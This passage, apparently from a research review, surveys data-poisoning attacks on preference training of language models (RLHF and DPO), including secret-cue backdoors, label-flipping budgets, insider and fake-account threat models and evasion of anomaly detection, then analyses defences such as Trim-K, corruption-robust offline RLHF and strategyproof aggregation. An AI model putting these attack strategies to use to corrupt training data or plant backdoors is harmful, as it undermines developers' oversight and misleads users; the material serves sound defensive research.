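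Finding those comparisons required a copy of the model already trained on the clean data. The most influential comparisons also differed from model to model, so an attacker who used a different model to select them might choose badly. A smaller $\lambda$, which lets the policy move further from the reference, made the attack more effective.

Attackers who could only reverse labels had to corrupt far more of them. With no cue in the prompts, reversing a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. Without a cue, honest labels on similar prompts contradict the false ones, whereas only the attacker labels prompts that contain a secret cue. RankPoison succeeded with 5%, but it was designed to produce longer answers, which the safety labels didn't strongly discourage.

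### Adding pairs or reversing existing labels

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how many comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce a policy of the attacker's choice. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the task completely and can write two answers that differ in any desired way, and that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

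Let $n$ be the number of existing comparisons, $w$ the reward weights that would lead to the attacker's policy, and $\eta$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. When each comparison involves single answers to a prompt, RLHF has an attack that requires no more than about

$$\frac{\eta\,\|w\|^2 + 2n\,\|w\|}{0.28}$$

added comparisons. If $\eta$ and the length of $w$ are both 1 and there is no other data, four are enough. With the 42,537 existing comparisons in the HH-RLHF harmlessness data, the limit rises to about 305,000, or seven times the size of the dataset. This is only an upper limit, and an attacker whose goal matches the existing labels may need to add nothing. But it can't explain why 1–5% was enough in the experiments.

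For DPO, the paper also proves a minimum number of comparisons the attacker must add, which grows with the squared distance between the parameters of the attacker's policy and those of the reference policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO resists attack better than RLHF when the attacker wants a policy far from the reference. However, the formula subtracts the number of existing comparisons, so with a large dataset the minimum can fall below zero and guarantee nothing. For the same 42,537 comparisons, a penalty strength of 1 and a model whose features have a length of at most 1, the minimum is above zero only when the distance exceeds about 109. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum is informative only for a distant target or a small dataset, but they expect real attackers to have distant targets.

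The paper doesn't cover attackers who reverse existing labels. They can need fewer false labels, because each reversal also removes an honest one. Suppose 1,000 labels bear on whether a chatbot should recommend a product, and 600 of them oppose it. To win a majority, an attacker would have to add 201 labels but reverse only 101. Reversing also leaves the dataset's size and text unchanged, so a developer has less to notice.

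The advantage depends on having suitable labels to reverse, so if no existing comparison mentions the product, the attacker has to add some. Well-designed new comparisons can also be more influential than existing ones, and there may be no honest labels on the same subject to counteract them.

### Ordinary users and compromised platforms

Some developers train on ratings from the public, so an attacker may not need a job as an annotator. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack by users who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. The attackers rewarded certain behaviour in narrow, artificial conversations, and the trained model later showed it in ordinary ones. A few hundred examples had measurable effects, even when mixed with honest feedback.

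A few hundred ratings could be 1% of a small dataset but a tiny fraction of what a popular chatbot collects. Rando and Tramèr suspect that the share of training examples that are corrupted matters more than their number. If so, an attacker would need many more ratings to affect a large service, perhaps from a network of fake accounts. Developers can make this harder by limiting how many ratings each account can contribute, or by training on only a sample of the ratings.

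An intruder or dishonest employee on the platform that stores the labels would be harder to stop. This person could see the whole dataset, train test models to find the most influential labels, and change those labels after the quality checks. RankPoison and the chosen-label attack on DPO both assume about this much knowledge, so they fit an insider better than a hired annotator. An insider with enough access could also alter the model directly, but a few changed labels might be harder to trace.

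### How realistic the assumptions are

The number of people needed to corrupt a given percentage of labels depends on how many people do the labelling. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had each supplied an equal share of the labels, each would have controlled 2.5%. One contractor could then have corrupted 0.5% of the labels by falsifying a fifth of their own, while corrupting 5% would have required two contractors to falsify all of theirs. Among 1,000 annotators with equal shares, the same attacks would take 5 and 50 people.

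Most hired annotators also couldn't choose from the whole dataset. An annotator who labels a random 2.5% of the harmlessness data would see only about five of the 212 most influential comparisons. An annotator who writes the prompts, as in HH-RLHF, has more power, because they can create their own cue and label the resulting answers. Having someone else label the answers would remove much of that power, unless the two cooperate.

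None of the attacks on HH-RLHF, SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF or UltraFeedback had to get past a full system of quality checks. Simple checks may not be enough to catch such attacks, though. Searching for harmful prompts doesn't expose an attack on safety data, because honest annotators write harmful prompts too. The corrupted answers in the *Best-of-Venom* experiments closely resembled the originals. A later version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attacks can evade existing methods for detecting unusual data.

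The experiments used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and most relied on comparisons of answers written by other models. A company that repeatedly collects new labels on its own model's answers might catch a backdoor in a later round if an honest annotator happened to trigger it. But repeated collection also lets an attacker see how the model responds and adjust. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

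Researchers created the false labels themselves in all of these dataset experiments, so the results don't measure how often real annotators attempt such attacks. OpenAI's explanation of the withdrawn GPT-4o update involved users' ordinary preferences, not an attack. A real attack could be hard to recognise, because no one can tell from a false label alone why an annotator gave it, and a backdoor might go unnoticed until someone used the cue.

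## Defences with guarantees against corrupted or strategic labels

A developer may never learn that someone has attacked the data, so some defences limit the damage without finding the false labels. They come with a worst-case guarantee that, whichever $K$ labels an attacker corrupts, the trained policy stays within a stated distance of the one that uncorrupted labels would have produced. The guarantee does not protect against bias in the uncorrupted labels. If those labels favour long answers, a policy trained on them will too, and so will any policy close to it.

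### Why corrections for random flips fail

Robust DPO, the loss that cancels random flips on average, assumes the same share of wrong labels on every kind of pair. Suppose an attacker takes 1,000 correct labels and reverses the 300 on pairs where one answer recommends a rival's product. A developer who knows the overall flip rate sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.3, but no correct labels on the product pairs remain to outweigh the false ones. The correction also makes every label 2.5 times as influential, including the false ones.

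### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose Trim-K Robust-DPO for attackers who reverse existing labels. It relies on a property that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) had used to design attacks. The property holds for log-linear policies, in which a fixed function turns each prompt and answer into a list of features $\psi(x,y)$ and training only learns a weight for each feature:

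$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}$$

Let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let $P$ be the probability that DPO's implied reward gives to the labelled choice. The gradient of the pair's loss, which determines how a training step changes the weights, is $-\lambda(1-P)\,v$. If someone reverses the label, the gradient becomes $\lambda P v$. The difference is

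$$\lambda P v + \lambda (1-P)\,v = \lambda v$$

$P$ cancels out, so flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. The length of this shift, $s = \lambda\|v\|$, is the pair's impact score. Flipping a label only changes the sign of $v$, so a developer can calculate the score without knowing whether the label is true.

Trim-K scores every pair before training, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. The removed pairs are those whose answers differ most in their features. The method does not try to identify false labels, so many of the removed labels may be correct.

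The total error in the average gradient has two parts. Trimming causes a bias even if every label is correct, because the remaining pairs differ from the full dataset. The attacker may also have flipped labels on pairs that survive the trimming. If the features have a length of at most 1, no score exceeds $2\lambda$, and for $N$ pairs the bounds are

$$\text{trimming bias} \le \frac{4\lambda K}{N}, \qquad \text{surviving attack} \le \frac{2\lambda K}{N-K}$$

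With $\lambda = 0.1$, $K = 100$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the trimming bias is at most $4 \times 0.1 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 0.004$. The surviving attack adds at most 0.002, so the total is at most 0.006.

Ordinary DPO, which has no defence, has a better bound than this. $K$ flips can shift its average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$, which is no more than $2\lambda K/N = 0.002$ in the example. The paper's more detailed bound for Trim-K contains this sum plus further terms, so it is always weaker than the bound for ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't show which defences are better.

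Trimming can still help, because the actual bias may be far below its bound. Suppose 100 pairs have a score of 0.2 and the rest have 0.02. Removing the 100 pairs lowers the worst-case effect of an attack from 0.002 to 0.0002, so trimming helps if its bias is below 0.0018. The bias is small when the removed and remaining pairs have similar average gradients, but checking this requires the clean labels.

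The scores can also rule out some attacks. In the example, 100 flips can shift the sum of all the gradients by at most 20, so they cannot make training converge to a target policy that requires a shift of 50. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives two conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can succeed.

### From the gradient to the policy

A small error in the gradient can build up over many training steps. To limit this, the proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region around the reference policy, where the loss curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction. If the gradient error is at most $\Delta$, the final weights are within $\Delta/\mu$ of those learned from clean labels, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$ for any prompt.

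These bounds can be too loose to use. In the paper's main experiment, the policy has 384 weights. If training can change all of them, $\mu$ cannot exceed about 0.000026 at $\lambda = 0.1$. With a gradient error of 0.006, the bounds then allow a distance of about 230 and a KL divergence of more than 26,000.

Yang's team therefore also tested versions with a penalty for moving the weights away from the reference policy. The penalty increases the curvature, which reduces the effect of a gradient error. But it also limits learning from correct labels, which adds to the distance from the clean policy.

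Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the $K$ highest-scoring ones less weight. The pair with rank $r$ gets the weight

$$w = e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$$

and all pairs below the top $K$ get a weight of 1. In the main experiment, $K$ was 48,000 and $\tau$ was 20,000, so the weights rose from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 at the cutoff. A small $\tau$ gives nearly the same result as Trim-K, and a very large one gives ordinary DPO.

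### What the experiments show about trimming

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from SHP, the dataset built from Reddit votes, and a small log-linear policy whose features came from a frozen text encoder. The researchers reversed 30% of the labels, selecting them at random, by highest impact score, or through a targeted attack. The targeted attack chose flips meant to move the policy as far from its starting point as clean training would have, but in the opposite direction. Ordinary DPO training moved the policy only part of the way to this target.

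The table gives the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt, so lower is better. "Penalty" means the penalty on changing the weights. Dr. DPO is the reweighting method described earlier, and WDPO is designed for cases where the training data differ from the data the policy is used on.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
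|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against the targeted attack, even though it had the true flip rate. Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and also discarded many correct labels.

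Most of the protection against the targeted attack came from the penalty, which lowered ordinary DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it only a little further. WDPO did best, but its divergence was 0.096 even without an attack. It probably resists false labels by learning less from every label.

The researchers repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons each from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, reversing 5% to 30% of the labels. This time they measured the divergence over only two answers per prompt, so the numbers are smaller. With 30% of labels reversed on HH-RLHF, the divergence was 0.120 for ordinary DPO and 0.071 for Trim-K with the penalty. With 5% reversed, ordinary DPO did better, at 0.015 against 0.039. The penalty without trimming gave 0.072 at 30% and 0.039 at 5%, so trimming made almost no difference. The other two datasets showed the same pattern.

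These results are discouraging for defence against realistic attacks. Published attacks on language models mostly corrupted 5% of the data or less, and at that level the penalty moved the policy further from the clean one than the targeted attack did. However, the experiments measured distance from the clean policy, not answer quality, so a defended policy could be further away on average and still be safer on the prompts an attacker targets.

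The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if too high, trimming discards more of the useful data. On clean SHP data, removing the top 30% of pairs produced a divergence of 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K with the same $K$ produced 0.007. In another test, 20% of labels were false and the researchers chose $K$ by comparing policies with the clean one, which a real developer couldn't do. Without the penalty, the best choice was $K = 0$ (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs.

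The theory doesn't cover neural policies, in which the effect of a flip changes during training. Yang's team tried a network with eight hidden units and reversed 30% of the labels. Trim-K with the penalty reached a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the 0.115 to 0.106. The method has not yet been tested on a full language model.

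### When the attacker can also change the recorded behaviour

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a stronger attacker, who inspects a finished dataset and changes up to a share $\varepsilon$ of its pairs. This attacker can falsify the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. The general method has three steps:

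1. Fit a reward function to the share $1-\varepsilon$ of labels that it explains best. The program drops the labels that the current reward makes least probable, refits the reward, and repeats.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the data nearly as well as the fitted one.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these reward functions.

The last step is called pessimism. Suppose the remaining reward functions give one route values between 4 and 6, and another route values between 1 and 9. The program takes the first route because its lowest value is higher. An attacker who makes the second route look excellent gains nothing if the data are still consistent with it being bad.

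The guarantee bounds how much reward the policy loses relative to the best policy, and its strength depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. If the comparisons vary in every feature, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted share $\varepsilon$, and the method needs only its first step, without the pessimism. Under two weaker conditions, which mainly require the data to cover what a good policy would do, the bound grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% therefore lowers the bound about 100-fold, tenfold or threefold, respectively.

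Coverage matters because false labels do the most harm where there are few honest ones. If only 50 of 10,000 comparisons involve stairs, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can outvote the honest labels on stairs two to one. A backdoor exploits the same scarcity of honest labels. The guarantee also applies only to the average reward, so a policy that misbehaves on one prompt in a million could still satisfy it.

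The bound is also loose. In the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ case it includes the factor $H^2 d^{3/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ is the number of features. If $H = d = 10$ and the other constants are 1, the bound on the loss is 316 when the corrupted share is 1%. But total rewards in this setting can differ by at most about 63, so the bound is informative only when the share is below 0.04%.

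The proofs assume that the developer knows $\varepsilon$ and that both the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a large grid world, and describe a test on language models as interesting but challenging. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem for several agents.

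### Attacks on labels collected during training

A program that collects labels as it learns can choose its questions, but an attacker can respond to those choices. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies this with a "dueling bandit", a learner that picks two actions each round and is told only which one the teacher prefers. The attacker sees both actions and the true label before deciding whether to reverse it, and can reverse at most $C$ labels.

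Their algorithm, RCDB, gives less weight to comparisons about which it is uncertain. A false label on an unfamiliar kind of comparison could otherwise change the estimated rewards a great deal, because few other labels would contradict it. Over $T$ rounds with $d$ features, the total reward lost by not choosing the best actions (the regret) grows at most as

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa} + \frac{dC}{\kappa}$$

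apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the attack. With $T = 10{,}000$, the square root is 100, so 100 false labels double the bound. If the attacker instead corrupts a fixed 1% of labels, $C$ reaches 10,000 after a million rounds while $\sqrt{T}$ is only 1,000. The average loss per round then never falls to zero. Di and colleagues also prove a lower limit that nearly matches this bound, so no algorithm could do much better in the worst case.

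The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. If gaps can reach 5, $\kappa$ is below 0.007, which makes both terms about 150 times their numerators. A refined version of the algorithm removes $\kappa$ from the first term but not from the term for the attack.

An earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) doesn't need to know how many labels are false, whereas RCDB has to use an estimate if $C$ is unknown. But the earlier algorithm works only with a fixed list of actions, and it assumes the attacker acts before seeing which pair the learner picks. RCDB can handle new situations and many possible actions, as a chatbot would need to, but it assumes rewards are linear in known features.

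Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (2025), designed an attack and a defence for agents that act over several steps. The agent under attack compares each new piece of behaviour with a fixed reference $m$ times and converts the share of wins into a reward. The attacker leaves the labels alone when the behaviour matches a target policy, and otherwise replaces them with random labels drawn as if the behaviour had earned no reward.

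In a simulated grid, moving right earned an average reward of 0.8 and moving down earned 0.2. Under attack, the agent learned to move down everywhere. The number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of actions the agent took, because the attacker has little to falsify when the agent follows the target policy.

The defence, called R-P2R, assumes that the attacker can reverse at most $C$ of the $m$ labels on each piece of behaviour. It raises an observed win share $q$ to

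$$q + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-q)$$

If 100 of 1,000 labels may be false and the behaviour won 60% of its comparisons, the program treats its win rate as 63.6%. This encourages the agent to retry behaviour that the attacker may have marked down. The guarantee also requires the number of comparisons, $m$, to be large enough, and once $C$ passes a certain level, the required $m$ grows in proportion to $C$.

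In the simulation, the agent chose the best move 97.72% of the time with both the attack and the defence, the same as with neither. But the paper's settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each piece of behaviour. The attacker could reverse about 5 million of these, or one in 1.6 million, and the correction changes the win share by less than one part in a million. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the defence would work with a realistic number of human labels.

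### Annotators who exaggerate

Some annotators may want only to pull the policy towards their own taste. Suppose five annotators compare equally good long and short answers. Four have no preference, and the fifth, if labelling honestly, would choose the long answer 60% of the time. Together they would choose long answers 52% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.08. If the fifth always picks the long answer, the overall share rises to 60% and the gap to 0.41. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a policy that initially wrote long and short answers equally often would then write long answers 98% of the time instead of 69%.

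A filter would struggle to detect this exaggeration, because the annotator might have given any one of these labels honestly. The exaggeration shows only in how rarely they choose the short answer, and someone with a sincere, strong preference would give the same labels.

Another approach is to combine people's preferences so that exaggerating gains them nothing. Suppose the five annotators instead state how many words an answer should have, and their true preferences are 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. The average is 200. If the last annotator claims to want 800, the average becomes 300, which is what they wanted. The median stays at 200 whether they say 300 or 800, and they could change it only by naming a number below 200, which would move it further from their preference. A rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting is called strategyproof.

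The median does not account for how far people are from the result. If three people want 100 words and two want 600, the median is 100 and the average is 300. If the harm to each person grows with the square of the distance, the median causes about 1.7 times as much total harm as the average. A group that controls more than half of the reports can move the median to any value.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof. A single person out of $k$ who misreports can make the policy substantially misaligned. They also prove that any strategyproof method must perform $k$ times worse than the optimal policy.

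An extreme example shows how a strategyproof rule can lose so much value. Suppose the developer picks one of ten annotators in advance and follows only that person's preferences. This rule is strategyproof because the chosen annotator has no reason to lie and the others can't affect the result. Suppose also that each annotator values their own favourite style at 10, a shared compromise at 9 and everyone else's favourite at 0. Following the chosen annotator produces a total value of 10, while the compromise would have produced 90.

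Kleine Buening's team avoid most of this loss by accepting only approximate strategyproofness, which means people may still gain a little by misreporting. Their algorithm combines a median with pessimism about uncertain rewards, and it approaches the optimal policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. This guarantee, like those of Mandal and colleagues, requires the data to cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

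None of these methods deals with annotators who care about their pay and not about the policy. Suppose a company pays a bonus for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague, and an annotator who prefers short answers believes that 70% of colleagues prefer long ones. By the annotator's estimate, choosing the long answer raises the chance of a bonus from 30% to 70%. If everyone reasons this way, the preferences of the 30% who favour short answers disappear from the data, and the near-perfect agreement makes the labels look reliable. Bonuses are safer on questions whose answers the company can check independently, such as whether a cited fact is true.
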